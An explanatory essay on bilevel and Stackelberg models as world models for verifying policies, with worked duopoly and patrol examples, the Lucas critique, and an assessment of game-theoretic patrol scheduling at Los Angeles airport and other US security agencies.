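# Bilevel and Stackelberg world models: checking a policy against participants' best responses

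## Leaders, followers and the model a policy is checked against

In a Stackelberg model, one party, the leader, commits to a course of action, and the others, the followers, respond once they have seen it. For example, a tax office leads and taxpayers follow. Similarly, a grid operator leads by publishing a tariff, and households follow by deciding when to run the washing machine. Bilevel optimization is the mathematics of the leader's problem. An optimization problem is bilevel if one of its constraints requires some of the variables to solve another optimization problem, which here is the follower's.

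Bilevel and Stackelberg models are used because policies change the behaviour of the people they govern. Checking a policy before it takes effect therefore requires predicting what people will do under it. If the check makes the easiest assumption, that people will carry on as before, a policy can pass and then fail as soon as they adjust.

The terms "leader" and "follower" come from economics. In *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (1934, English translation 2011), the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg started from the fact that economists understood monopoly and markets with very many sellers, but disagreed about the cases in between. He went back to two French predecessors, Augustin Cournot and Joseph Bertrand, who had studied markets with two sellers. He often used the verb *sich richten* for how firms behave in such markets, which Wassily Leontief, an early reviewer, translated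 as "to follow". In a comment on the publisher's page for the book, the economist Eric Maskin credits the model with anticipating subgame perfect equilibrium, the later idea that every move in a sequence must be the best one available when the player makes it.

Bracken and McGill (1973), of the Institute for Defense Analyses in Virginia, introduced the general mathematical form in *Mathematical Programs with Optimization Problems in the Constraints*. According to Kleinert, Labbé and colleagues, in *A Survey on Mixed-Integer Programming Techniques in Bilevel Optimization*, the first application was finding the cheapest mix of weapons. Agricultural planners and chemical engineers took up the method over the following decade or so.

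### A proof about a model

The clearest vocabulary for checking a policy comes from AI safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems in safety-critical settings should come with quantitative guarantees as well as test results. Their approach has three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's output affects the world. The *safety specification* is a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The *verifier* is a procedure that proves that the specification holds in the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails. The output might be a steering command, but if it is a tariff or a patrol schedule, the AI system is in effect a policy-maker.

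An appendix defines this formally. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A specification ψ takes a policy π and a world model m, and returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range. The definition includes m rather than the real world because a proof needs mathematical objects, and m is the verifier's only representation of the world.

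Without m, a verifier can prove only modest specifications. It can prove that a pricing program never outputs a tariff above some ceiling from the program alone. To prove that no household ends up without heating, which is the kind of claim people usually care about, it needs a description of what households do when they see the tariff.

The proof is therefore only as reliable as the model. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) lists the conditions under which an accepted proof makes a deployed system safe, including that the verifier is sound, the definitions capture what people mean by safety, and the model matches the deployed system. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest discounting the guarantee to allow for model error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With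 a one per cent chance of error per step and a hundred steps, this lower bound is about 37 per cent.

The discount works only if ε is trustworthy, though, and human responses make ε hard to estimate reliably. Dalrymple and colleagues give an example in their discussion of testing. A self-driving car covers a million miles without trouble, and its makers infer a low failure rate. Human drivers then get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, so the inference may no longer hold, even though the original measurements were sound.

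Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They propose that the world model instead list a set of possible behaviours for each person, with no indication of which is likelier. The verifier must then confirm that the specification holds for every combination of these behaviours. Similarly, an engineer can certify a bridge by checking every load up to a limit, without forecasting the traffic.

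The difficulty then lies in choosing the set. It has to include what people really do, because the proof doesn't cover behavior outside it, but if it includes everything people could physically do, hardly any policy will pass. Bilevel models offer a principled way to choose the set, which is to include whatever the participants would do if they pursued their own goals under the policy being checked.

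### The follower's problem inside the leader's

Let x be the leader's decision and y the follower's. A *best response* to x is a y that gives the follower the highest payoff available once the leader has chosen x. The *response set* is the set of follower actions that the model treats as possible under x. In the standard bilevel model it consists of the best responses and nothing else, and mathematicians write it S(x). In the form that Goerigk, Kurtz and colleagues (2025), in *Connections between Robust and Bilevel Optimization*, use, the leader's problem is:

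- choose x to minimize F(x, y)
- subject to G(x, y) ≤ 0
- and y ∈ S(x), where S(x) is the set of all y that minimize f(x, y) subject to g(x, y) ≤ 0.

F is the leader's cost and f is the follower's. (Maximizing a profit is the same as minimizing its negative.) The constraints g limit what the follower can do. A safety specification fits naturally in G, because G can depend on both the leader's decision and the follower's reaction. If S(x) has several members, the problem is incomplete until it specifies which one the follower picks.

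The third line is the most important part of the formulation. In an example from Kleinert and colleagues, the leader chooses a number x and the follower chooses a number y. The leader wants y to be small and the follower wants it to be large. The follower may pick any y from 0 up to a ceiling that depends on x and never falls below 1. The follower always picks the ceiling, so the best value the leader can get is 1. Without the third line, the leader would choose y as well, and the best value would be 0.

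The same example shows why it matters whether a specification constrains the leader or the follower. Suppose the specification is y ≤ 1/2. If it constrains the leader, the problem has no solution, because the follower chooses a y above 1/2 whatever x the leader picks. If it constrains the follower, every x works, because the follower now stops at 1/2. The follower's preferences are the same in both cases, but in the second the modeller has assumed that the follower obeys. That may be reasonable for a perfectly enforced rule, but for most rules the check was supposed to find out whether participants obey.

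### Two firms

Two firms sell the same product. The first makes q1 units and the second makes q2, and the price is 120 − q1 − q2. Production costs nothing, so a firm's profit is its output times the price.

Given q1, the second firm's profit is q2 × (120 − q1 − q2). This is a parabola in q2 that equals zero at q2 = 0 and q2 = 120 − q1, so it peaks halfway between them. The second firm's only best response is therefore (120 − q1)/2.

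If the firms choose at the same time, neither can react to the other. The usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of outputs in which each is a best response to the other. Here, each firm produces 40 units, the price is 40, and each firm earns a profit of 1,600.

Now suppose the first firm chooses its output before the second, and the second sees that choice. If the first produces q1, the second produces (120 − q1)/2, and the price is also (120 − q1)/2. The leader's profit is q1 × (120 − q1)/2, which peaks at q1 = 60. The follower then produces 30, and the price falls to 30. The leader earns 1,800, which is 200 more than when the firms chose simultaneously, and the follower earns 900, which is 700 less.

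Once the rival has settled on 30 units, the leader would do better with 45 than with 60, and would bring in 2,025. The pair of 60 and 30 is therefore not a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The leader keeps to 60 only because it cannot change its quantity after the rival responds. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, says the whole approach requires an absolute commitment that the follower sees before moving.

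Conitzer illustrates it with a smaller game. The leader picks Up or Down and the follower picks Left or Right. The payoffs, leader's first, are (1, 1) for Up and Left, (3, 0) for Up and Right, (0, 0) for Down and Left, and (2, 1) for Down and Right. Up is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so in simultaneous play the leader goes Up, the follower goes Left, and each gets 1. A leader who can commit to Down gets 2, because the follower then prefers Right. Announcing Down without being committed to it doesn't work, because the follower can work out that the leader would switch to Up at the last moment. A leader who can commit to probabilities (a *mixed strategy*) can do better still. If the leader plays Up 49 per cent of the time and Down 51 per cent, the follower still prefers Right, and the leader has an expected payoff of 2.49.

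The leader-follower model suits a published tariff or a statute better than it suits a statement of intent. If participants think the policy-maker will back down, or never hear of the policy, the model does not describe the game they are playing.

### A check that passes and a policy that fails

Suppose the two firms, which each produce 40 units at a price of 40, sell tobacco, and the state owns the first firm. The health ministry wants a price of at least 55, so it proposes that the state firm cut its output to 20 units and hold it there.

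An analyst builds a world model from current data, in which the rival makes 40 units. The price after the cut is 120 − 20 − 40 = 60, so the specification holds with 5 to spare. The arithmetic and logic are right, and a verifier would rightly accept the proof.

But at a price of 60 the rival earns 2,400 by staying at 40 units, and it can earn 2,500 by making 50. So it makes 50, the price falls to 50, and the specification fails.

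The mistake is not confined to this one cut:

| State firm's output | Price if the rival stays at 40 | Rival's best response | Price after the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 25 | 55 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| 20 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 70 | 55 | 55 |
| 0 | 80 | 60 | 60 |

If the model holds the rival's output fixed, each unit the state firm cuts raises the price by 1. The actual rise is only a half, because the rival replaces half of each cut. Every output up to 25 therefore meets the target in the frozen model, but only outputs up to 10 meet it once the rival responds. If the ministry had asked for a price of 65, the frozen model would have given an output of 15, but no output would achieve that price, because it reaches only 60 even if the state firm shuts down entirely.

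The frozen model may look accurate for a while. If the rival takes a few months to expand, the price will be 60 in the meantime, exactly as forecast.

A cautious analyst who doesn't want to make assumptions about the rival could use worst-case or min-max planning, which mathematicians call robust optimization. This method picks the decision that does best if everything uncertain turns out as badly as the model allows. If the rival could make anything up to 120 units, the worst case is a price of zero whatever the state firm does, so every policy fails, including the cut to 10 units that would have worked. That worst case is also unrealistic, because a rival who floods the market earns nothing. Goerigk and colleagues explain that the second player's objective in robust optimization is always to harm the first player, while in bilevel optimization it can be anything.

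On this view, worst-case planning is close to being a special case of bilevel planning, and the mathematics mostly supports this. Goerigk and colleagues find that most types of robust problem can be reformulated as bilevel problems, though the reverse need not be true. *Bilevel Programming Problems* (2025) contains a proof of one such equivalence, for the standard min-max solution. In a two-player zero-sum game, where whatever one side gains the other loses, the best commitment, the worst-case strategy and the Nash strategy are the same. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) notes that this follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. Most regulators and the firms they regulate, such as a health ministry and a tobacco company, are not in a zero-sum game, so the choice between the three models usually matters.

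### The Lucas critique

Economists know the general form of the frozen-rival mistake as the Lucas critique. In 1976 Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, attacked the way in which governments used large statistical models of the economy. Such a model has the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)),

where y is the state of the economy, x stands for policy and other outside forces, ε is random noise, and θ is a list of fixed numbers that summarize behaviour, such as how much of an extra dollar people spend. Economists estimated θ from past data. Then they fed in different policies x, kept θ where it was, and compared the results.

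Lucas objected to treating θ as fixed. θ reflects people's decisions, and people make the decisions that suit their circumstances, including policy, so θ changes when the policy rule changes. He proposed writing it as θ(λ), where λ stands for the parameters of the policy rule, and making the estimation of that function the real task. In the tobacco example, the analyst used the number 40 for θ but should have used the function (120 − q1)/2.

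His best-known case is the trade-off between inflation and unemployment, the Phillips curve. In his version, each seller sees the price of its own good rise and cannot tell whether demand for that good has gone up or whether all prices are rising together. It hedges and produces somewhat more. Across the economy this gives

output = trend + c × (inflation − expected inflation),

with c positive. As long as average inflation stays put, expected inflation is a constant, and the data show a dependable relation in which more inflation goes with more output. A government that reads this as a menu, and raises inflation for good, finds that sellers come to expect the higher rate. The bracket goes back to zero on average and output goes back to trend.

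A standard estimate can also understate a policy's effect. Lucas calculated that a tax credit for investment might stimulate several times more investment than a standard estimate implied, if firms understood the rule for when the credit applied. The error can also appear immediately. When a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, people keep up their spending because they know the tax will end, so the share of disposable income they spend jumps.

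The critique is awkward for verification because Lucas also argued that a model's forecasting success under the old rules is no evidence that it can evaluate a change of policy. He accepted that the models forecast well and expected them to improve. But a forecaster can keep adjusting θ as it drifts, while a policy-maker needs to know in advance how θ will change under the new rules. Yu (2026) similarly concludes in *Towards Safe World Models* that predictive accuracy alone does not guarantee the safety of the learned world models that AI systems plan with, for broader reasons that include errors in observation, memory and execution.

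Lucas did think there was some hope of forecasting how people will respond to a policy change if it is made as a rule that everyone has discussed and understood. When a policy changes through a series of unexplained decisions, people learn of it slowly and by guesswork, and no outsider can predict what they will do. He concluded that policy-makers who want to forecast citizens' responses must share their plans with them. Conitzer attaches a similar condition to Stackelberg models, that the follower sees the commitment, though Lucas reached his through statistics and wrote before most of the modern work on commitment.

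A model can have optimizing agents in every equation and still describe their responses wrongly. Lucas wanted economists to build models on "deep" parameters such as tastes and technology, which policy supposedly doesn't change, and he and the other New Classical economists did so. One reply is the title of a 2015 blog post, *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique*.

In the tobacco example, a mistake about the rival's costs is enough to make the check wrong. Suppose the analyst models the rival as a profit-maximizer but believes that each unit costs the rival 10 to make, when it actually costs nothing. The computed best response to the state firm's 20 units is then 45 instead of 50. The computed price is exactly 55, so the policy passes the check, but the real price is still 50. A rival that does not maximize profit at all could make the calculation wrong just as easily,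 in either direction. Assuming that the rival will do what is best for it, rather than what it did last year, removes the error only if the analyst knows what is best for the rival and the rival does it.

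## Stackelberg security games and their use at airports

In a security game, the leader is a defender, such as an airport police force, and the follower is an attacker. The defender has more places to protect than patrols to send. The attacker watches, learns how often each place has a guard, and then picks a place to attack.

From 2007, a research group at the University of Southern California turned this model into software, which American security agencies used to schedule patrols. Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010) describe the first two systems in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*. They recommend the approach wherever intelligent opponents can observe the defence, the targets differ in value, and the defender cannot cover them all. Subway checkpoints and port inspections also fit that description.

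### Targets, patrols and payoffs

A *target* is anything the attacker might hit, such as a terminal, a road or a flight. For each target, the defender chooses a *coverage probability*, the chance that a patrol is there when an attack comes. The defender and the attacker each have one payoff if a patrol covers the target and another if no patrol does.

In an example from Jain and colleagues, an attack on an uncovered target gives the attacker 30 and costs the defender 20. An attack on a covered target costs the attacker 10 and gives the defender 5. If the coverage probability is c, the expected payoffs are:

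- for the attacker, 30(1 − c) − 10c
- for the defender, 5c − 20(1 − c).

The attacker's expected payoff falls to zero at c = 3/4. Above that coverage, an attacker who can choose not to attack, for a payoff of zero, will do so.

The payoffs depend only on which target the attacker hits and whether a patrol covers it. If a bomb goes off in an unguarded terminal 1, the payoffs are the same whether the nearest patrol was in terminal 2 or terminal 3. With ten patrols and a hundred targets, this assumption lets the defender choose only a hundred coverage probabilities, instead of a probability for each of the about 17 trillion ways to place the patrols.

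In *Game Theory for Security*, Tambe, Jain and colleagues also assume that coverage always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The game is still not zero-sum, because one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. For example, an attacker may value the publicity even if the police catch him.

### Two targets and one patrol

In a simple example, one patrol guards two targets, A and B. The patrol is at A with probability c and at B with probability 1 − c. If the attacker strikes A when it is uncovered, the attacker gains 6 and the defender loses 10. If the attacker strikes B when it is uncovered, the attacker gains 3 and the defender loses 1. If the target is covered, neither side gains or loses anything.

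Suppose every past attack has been on A. An analyst who assumes the attacker's behaviour won't change will keep the patrol at A all the time (c = 1) and predict no loss. But the attacker can see that B never has a guard and will attack there, so the defender loses 1.

To find a better schedule, the analyst has to model the attacker's choice. The attacker's expected payoff is 6(1 − c) from attacking A and 3c from attacking B. The attacker therefore prefers A if c is below 2/3 and B if c is above 2/3.

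| Chance that the patrol is at A | Attacker's payoff at A | Attacker's payoff at B | Attack comes at | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | A | 10 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 1.5 | A | 5 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 2 | B | 0.67 |
| 10/11 | 0.55 | 2.73 | B | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | B | 1 |

While the attacker goes to A, the defender's loss is 10(1 − c), so more coverage of A helps. Once the attacker has switched to B, the loss is c, so more coverage of A hurts. The best schedule is at the point of the switch, where c = 2/3 and the predicted loss is 0.67. (At that point the attacker gains 2 from either target, and the standard solution assumes that he picks B, which a later section examines.)

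Suppose the safety specification requires an expected loss of at most 0.8. The schedule with c = 1 passes easily in the frozen model but fails in use. When the model includes the attacker's response, only schedules with c between 2/3 and 0.8 pass.

### Why a random schedule and a commitment help

A defender who had to stay at one target would choose A and lose 1. The random schedule cuts that loss by a third, even though it leaves A unguarded a third of the time. The patrol only has to be at A often enough to make B the more attractive target, and it can spend the rest of its time at B, where the attack will come.

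A random patrol also needs the right probabilities. If the patrol splits its time equally, the attacker stays with A and the defender loses 5, which is much worse than standing at A all day. Jain and colleagues warn against two simple ways of randomizing. Equal probabilities ignore differences in the targets' importance, and probabilities weighted by the targets' value ignore attackers' ability to adapt. In the two-target game, weights in proportion to the defender's costs (ten to one) give c = 10/11 and a loss of 0.91. This schedule also minimizes the worst-case loss, because the defender loses 0.91 on average whichever target the attacker picks. Knowing the attacker's preferences therefore reduces the defender's average loss by 0.24, provided that the knowledge is correct.

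As with the two firms, the leader gains from being unable to change its mind. In the Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, the patrol is at A two thirds of the time, the attacker hits A one time in eleven, and the defender loses 0.91. A defender who commits to the same probabilities loses only 0.67, because it will not move the patrol to B when the attacker goes there. Jain and colleagues cite a general result by Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir that being able to commit to a mixed strategy never lowers the leader's equilibrium payoff. Committing to a single action can lower it. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, a player who commits to rock loses because the opponent will play paper.

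The attacker has to see the probabilities to which the defender commits, not where the patrol will be on the day. The Los Angeles airport police did not keep their system secret. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, mention coverage on local television and in *Newsweek*, and report that experts considered the visibility a benefit because it adds to deterrence.

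### One linear program per attacker action

The defender can find the best schedule for two targets with a little algebra, but needs a general method for eight terminals or two thousand flights. Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published one in 2006, and *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, by Conitzer and Korzhyk, calls it the standard approach.

The method relies on linear programs, which are optimization problems whose objective and constraints are all weighted sums of the unknowns. Computers solve them quickly. The defender's problem is not a linear program as it stands, because the attacker's choice jumps. As c passes 2/3 in the two-target game, the attack moves from A to B and the loss drops from 3.33 to 0.67. But if the attacker's choice is known, everything else is linear. So the method tries each possible choice in turn:

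1. Pick a target and suppose that the attacker hits it.
2. Find the coverage probabilities that are best for the defender if the attack comes there, subject to the constraint that no other target gives the attacker more.
3. Do the same for every other target, and keep the schedule with the best result.

The constraint in step 2 is the follower's optimality condition, the third line of the bilevel problem, written as a list of inequalities. Trying single targets is enough because, if an attacker's best response is to choose at random among several targets, each of those targets is also a best response on its own.

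The two-target game needs two linear programs. For an attack on A, the defender minimizes 10(1 − c) subject to 6(1 − c) ≥ 3c. The constraint limits c to at most 2/3, so the smallest loss is 3.33. For an attack on B, the defender minimizes c subject to 3c ≥ 6(1 − c). Here c must be at least 2/3, so the smallest loss is 0.67. The second loss is smaller, so the defender uses the schedule from the second program. In larger games, some programs have no solution because no schedule would make the attacker choose that target, and the method skips them.

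Conitzer and Korzhyk show that the separate programs can be merged into one. Its solution is the best correlated strategy for the leader to commit to, meaning a probability distribution over pairs of leader and follower actions.

### Several kinds of attacker

The police do not know who will attack. The attacker could be a well-financed terrorist group, a smuggler or an amateur, each with different goals. A *Bayesian* Stackelberg game models this uncertainty with several attacker types, each with its own payoffs and probability. Each type observes the schedule and plays its best response, and the defender wants the schedule with the best average result.

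Suppose some attackers in the two-target game gain 6 from an uncovered A, like the others, but only 1 from an uncovered B. They keep attacking A until c reaches 6/7. If they make up a fifth of all attackers, the defender's average loss is 1.2 at c = 2/3. At c = 6/7 both types attack B and the average loss is 0.86, so the defender should raise c to 6/7. If these attackers make up less than a fourteenth of the total, raising c to 6/7 increases the average loss, so the defender should keep c at 2/3.

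The best schedule is therefore insensitive to the mix of attackers over a wide range, then changes abruptly. Pita, Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern in their model of airport checkpoints in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*. With two attacker types, the schedule's probabilities stayed the same as the share of one type went from 10 to 90 per cent, and changed only at the extremes.

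Solving one linear program per action still works with several attacker types, but it becomes slow. The method has to treat all the types as one attacker, whose action is a list with a target for each type, and each list needs its own linear program. Two types and two targets make four lists, but four types and eight terminals make 8⁴ = 4,096.

DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver), the program behind the first airport system, avoids the combined lists. Once the schedule is fixed, each type makes its choice without regard to the others, so DOBSS keeps a separate payoff table for each type. Let x(i) be the probability of the i-th patrol plan, and let p(k) be the probability of attacker type k. The switch q(k, j) is 1 if type k attacks target j and 0 otherwise, and each type has exactly one switch at 1. R and C hold the payoffs of the defender and the attacker. DOBSS then solves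 this problem:

- maximize the sum, over all k, i and j, of p(k) × R(k, i, j) × x(i) × q(k, j)
- subject to 0 ≤ a(k) − Σᵢ C(k, i, j) x(i) ≤ (1 − q(k, j)) × M, for every type k and target j.

M is a very large number. The sum in the second line is type k's expected payoff from attacking target j. The left-hand inequality makes a(k) at least as large as that sum for every target. The right-hand inequality has no effect on targets whose switch is 0, because M is so large. For the target whose switch is 1, the right-hand side is zero, so the expected payoff there must equal a(k), which makes the chosen target a best response.

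The first line is not linear because it multiplies x by q. DOBSS replaces each product with a new variable, which gives a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Standard software can solve such programs, although the running time can grow exponentially.

Pita and colleagues timed both methods on a week of data from the airport's dog patrols, with 784 patrol plans and eight terminals. DOBSS solved the game with four attacker types, the minimum the police considered necessary, within 80 seconds. The older method could not solve it with more than two types in 20 minutes.

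### Four systems in use

The Los Angeles airport police began using ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes) in August 2007 to place vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport. In November they started using it to assign bomb-sniffing dogs to the eight terminals. In the checkpoint model the attacker picks a road or decides not to attack, and the software builds a new game for every time slot of every day.

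Security experts supplied confidential formulas that calculate each target's payoffs from passenger numbers, the cost of the infrastructure and the publicity value of an attack. The chance of catching someone at a checkpoint falls as traffic increases, because officers miss more. Jain and colleagues say they would ideally have obtained the attackers' payoffs from the attackers, but this was impossible, so the experts estimated them from intelligence.

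Officers could override the schedule by forcing a checkpoint at a given time and place, forbidding one, or requiring at least one within a set of time slots. Pita and colleagues illustrate the effect of an override using an example with three roads and two checkpoints. The software puts the checkpoints on the first and second roads 70 per cent of the time, and on each of the other two pairs of roads 15 per cent of the time. If an officer forbids checkpoints on the third road, they go on the first two every time. A watcher who notices can then drive in by the third road with no risk of meeting a checkpoint. The claim of optimality applies to the computed probabilities, so it may no longer hold if officers override the schedule often. ARMOR warns the officer if an override conflicts badly with the computed schedule, but leaves the override in place.

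IRIS (Intelligent Randomization in Scheduling) does a similar job on a much larger scale. The Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on passenger flights, began piloting it on international flights in October 2009. The targets are flights. A marshal must fly a tour that returns to the home city and leaves enough time between flights, so the model includes only tours that meet such constraints.

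There were too many flights for experts to value one at a time. One test on real data covered 2,571 flights in a week, each with four payoffs, for a total of 10,284 numbers. With IRIS, experts instead enter values for attributes, and the software combines these into a value for each flight using a standard model of terrorism risk based on threat, vulnerability and consequence. This reduced the input in the same test to 114 numbers, and that count does not grow with the number of flights. Officials could change the payoffs of a single flight, draw another schedule from the same probabilities, or reassign marshals by hand.

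The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees American airport security and the air marshal service, commissioned a more general tool. GUARDS (Game-theoretic Unpredictable and Randomly Deployed Security) covers the hundreds of security activities that an airport can run in addition to routine passenger screening, against many kinds of threat. At the end of 2009, Pita, Bellamane and colleagues reported in *Security Applications* on tests at Pittsburgh and Los Angeles. When Tambe and colleagues wrote their overview a few years later, the TSA was still evaluating GUARDS and had not decided whether to use it nationwide.

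The US Coast Guard has used PROTECT (Port Resilience Operational / Tactical Enforcement to Combat Terrorism) in the port of Boston since April 2011 and later extended it to New York. Its schedules specify when a patrol starts, which pieces of infrastructure it visits and what it does at each. PROTECT also differs from the model described so far by using a quantal response model, in which the attacker sometimes makes mistakes. Tambe and colleagues do not report where the payoffs in GUARDS and PROTECT came from or what officers could override.

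### How the developers tested them

Taylor and colleagues, from the same research group, listed ways to evaluate a deployed security system, including mathematical analysis, simulation, laboratory studies, operational records, expert reviews and mock attacks. They rated each method for accuracy and cost, giving game-theoretic analysis high accuracy and low cost, and mock attacks low accuracy and high cost. "Accuracy" here must largely mean precision and repeatability, because they also say that mathematical analysis needs strong and sometimes questionable assumptions.

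Most of the published numbers come from that kind of analysis. Jain and colleagues compared ARMOR's schedules for dog patrols with schedules that treat all terminals equally. With six dog teams, the equal schedule gave the police an average score of −1.47 across four games. ARMOR's schedule scored 1.11 with three teams and 4.41 with six. In a test with a week of real flights and invented payoffs, an equal schedule scored 81 per cent of what IRIS's schedule did.

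The optimizer was bound to win these comparisons because it picks the best schedule against an attacker with assumed payoffs and reasoning, and the simulated attacker has those same payoffs and reasoning. The optimizer got a better result with half as many dogs, which is a large advantage, but the comparisons measure its real size only if real attackers resemble the simulated one.

In one experiment, Taylor and colleagues multiplied the police's losses from successful attacks by four. The schedules for one and three checkpoints did not change, and the schedule for two changed slightly. This offers limited reassurance, because the test did not vary the attacker's payoffs. In the two-target game, multiplying both of the defender's losses by four also leaves the best c at 2/3, since the attacker's payoffs determine the coverage at which he switches targets. An error in those payoffs does much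 more harm. If the analyst thinks A is worth 3 to the attacker when it is worth 6, the computed schedule is c = 1/2 and the predicted loss is 0.5, but the attacker goes to A and the actual loss is 5.

The comparison with the airport's earlier schedules needs weaker assumptions. The police used to rotate a single checkpoint among the roads, with some random variation, but never used the same road two days running, so anyone who saw a checkpoint on a road knew that road would be clear the next day. Jain and colleagues simulated one checkpoint on five roads and an attacker who watches for patterns for up to 100 days. They compared ARMOR's schedule with a strict rotation and with a random schedule that never repeats a road on consecutive days. Over 100 trials with randomly drawn payoffs, ARMOR's schedule had the best average result. The simulated attacker has to learn from what he sees, and exploiting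 a rotation takes very little skill, so the finding does not depend much on how clever real attackers are.

The checkpoint records are harder to interpret. Officers found 4 drug offences at checkpoints in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008. In January 2009, seven stops turned up firearms, including 16 handguns in one car. But the number of checkpoints varied over the period, and Jain and colleagues caution against drawing many conclusions. Taylor and colleagues mention that a larger budget had allowed the police to run several checkpoints a day instead of one, which could account for much of the increase. They also point out that nobody knows how many weapons got through. Without that number, a rise in seizures could mean that the checkpoints caught a larger share of smugglers or that more smugglers came.

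Experts judged both systems favourably. Outside reviewers from Israel considered ARMOR a key part of the airport's defences, and a senior officer told a congressional committee that the airport had become safer, partly because of ARMOR. The air marshal service evaluated IRIS itself and concluded that it met the requirements, but did not disclose the details. The police at Los Angeles hardly ever overrode ARMOR's schedules, which the developers took as a sign of confidence. These judgements are useful evidence, since an experienced officer would probably notice an absurd schedule. But the experts who reviewed the schedules had no better record of attackers' choices than the experts who supplied the payoffs.

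A red team, made up of security professionals who play the attackers, would provide more independent evidence. Taylor and colleagues note that live exercises of this kind are rarely run, because guards who don't know about the exercise may hurt the people taking part. Nobody had run one against ARMOR. For PROTECT, Tambe and colleagues report an analysis by mock attackers and a comparison with schedules drawn up by people, but give no results for either. A later section covers the group's laboratory experiments, in which volunteers attacked the schedules.

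### What the auditors found

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has reviewed the air marshal service's management several times. It did not test the scheduling algorithm, so its findings do not establish how well IRIS works, but they do show which decisions officials made before the software ran.

GAO's *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2016) describes how officials choose which international flights air marshals will cover. They hold quarterly meetings to decide which countries and airports to cover, and how heavily, based on intelligence and known weaknesses. They confirm the choice at monthly meetings and select flights. Then they run the proposed flights through IRIS to make sure the coverage is unpredictable.

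GAO criticized how the service made its larger decisions. The service divided its marshals between domestic and international flights to cover as many flights as its travel budget and staff numbers allowed, without considering risk. For domestic flights, it chose the areas to concentrate on by consulting 30 experts, without a formal risk assessment. It kept no record of its reasons for choosing international destinations, so neither the service nor an outside auditor could check whether those reasons were related to risk. The Department of Homeland Security agreed with all of GAO's recommendations.

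Such a schedule can be optimal for the flights in the model even if the model leaves out most of the attacker's options. An attacker who finds international flights too well guarded can switch to a domestic flight, but a game with only international flights cannot represent that move. Leaving out domestic flights repeats the mistake of the analyst who leaves the patrol at A, this time in the choice of which targets to model. Taylor and colleagues accept a similar boundary for ARMOR. They count it as a success if ARMOR drives attackers from Los Angeles airport to another target, because the airport police have only the airport to protect, though a national agency could hardly take the same view.

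A year later, GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) examined which of the TSA's measures had evidence behind them. The TSA had data on the effectiveness of passenger and baggage screening and of explosives-detection dogs, but not of air marshals. This makes sense, because a tester can hide a dummy bomb in a suitcase and see whether a dog finds it, but there is no such simple test of whether marshals deter hijackers, which is their main purpose.

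In *Federal Air Marshal Service*, testimony to Congress, GAO director Sherman (2024) reported that in 2017 the TSA had no methods for measuring how well it deterred attacks. The TSA has since commissioned several studies, including one on how attackers shift to other targets when they notice a security measure. The air marshal service stopped setting annual goals for domestic and international flights in 2018, and GAO closed a related recommendation as no longer valid.

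### Rare attacks and deterrence

The assumption about how attackers respond is the part of a security game that most needs testing, but there is almost no data on real attacks to test it with. Suppose that an airport would suffer one attack every twenty years on average without a new schedule. Even if the schedule did nothing, the airport would have about a 78 per cent chance of going five years without an attack. If the schedule works, there will be even fewer attacks to learn from. A single attack would not test the assumption well either, because a model with several attacker types can explain an attack on almost any target.

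Deterrence makes this worse, since measuring it would require counting the attacks that people abandoned because of the patrols, which Taylor and colleagues call a generally unmeasurable counterfactual. Developers can include deterrence in the model by giving the attacker the option to stay at home. In the simulations of ARMOR with two or three checkpoints, one of the two attacker types does stay at home. But that result follows from the payoffs chosen for that type, so it isn't evidence that the payoffs are right.

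Jain and colleagues explain why they did not run a controlled trial, in which the police would alternate between the old schedule and the new one for six months to a year and compare the results. The number of attackers, the number of travellers and world politics would all have to stay constant. Attackers also respond to what they have observed over a long period, so a defence that keeps changing would provoke different behaviour from a permanent one. The trial would also raise an ethical problem, because the police would spend half of it using a schedule they believed to be worse.

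The developers answer that no single test can settle the matter, so evaluators should collect as many kinds of evidence as possible and see whether they agree. They also argue that, because no system gives complete protection, ARMOR should be compared with the alternative, a rotation that a patient observer could predict. Psychologists have shown that people are bad at producing random sequences, a task computers do well. Jain and colleagues suggest that the most conclusive evidence may be that the agencies adopted the software and kept using it.

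This is a convincing case for replacing the old schedules, apart from the last point. An agency might keep a tool because it saves work, and the Los Angeles police did say that ARMOR had freed them from routine scheduling. The case for unpredictability hardly depends on the attacker's exact payoffs, because almost any attacker can exploit a fixed rotation. But a verifier who has to certify that the expected loss is at most 0.8 needs to know where the attacker will switch from A to B, and none of the evidence from the airports helps determine that. In their paper on ARMOR, Pita and colleagues say that the schedule makes optimal use of the available officers provided that the rewards in the model are accurate.

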